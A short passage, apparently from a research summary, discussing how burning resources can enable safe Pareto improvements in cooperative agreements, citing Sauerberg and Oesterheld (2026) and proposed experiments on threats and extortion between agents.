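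Burning resources can also help parties that want to cooperate. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies agreements that replace a dangerous game with a better one while keeping the players' incentives the same. In one example, any change that improves a particular outcome for the first player also benefits the second, which would change the incentives. The agreement becomes possible if the second player promises to burn what it gains. The players negotiate jointly and in good faith, so the result doesn't show that an extortionist would choose to burn its own property. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments could let other agents make both kinds of threat and measure how much each extracts.
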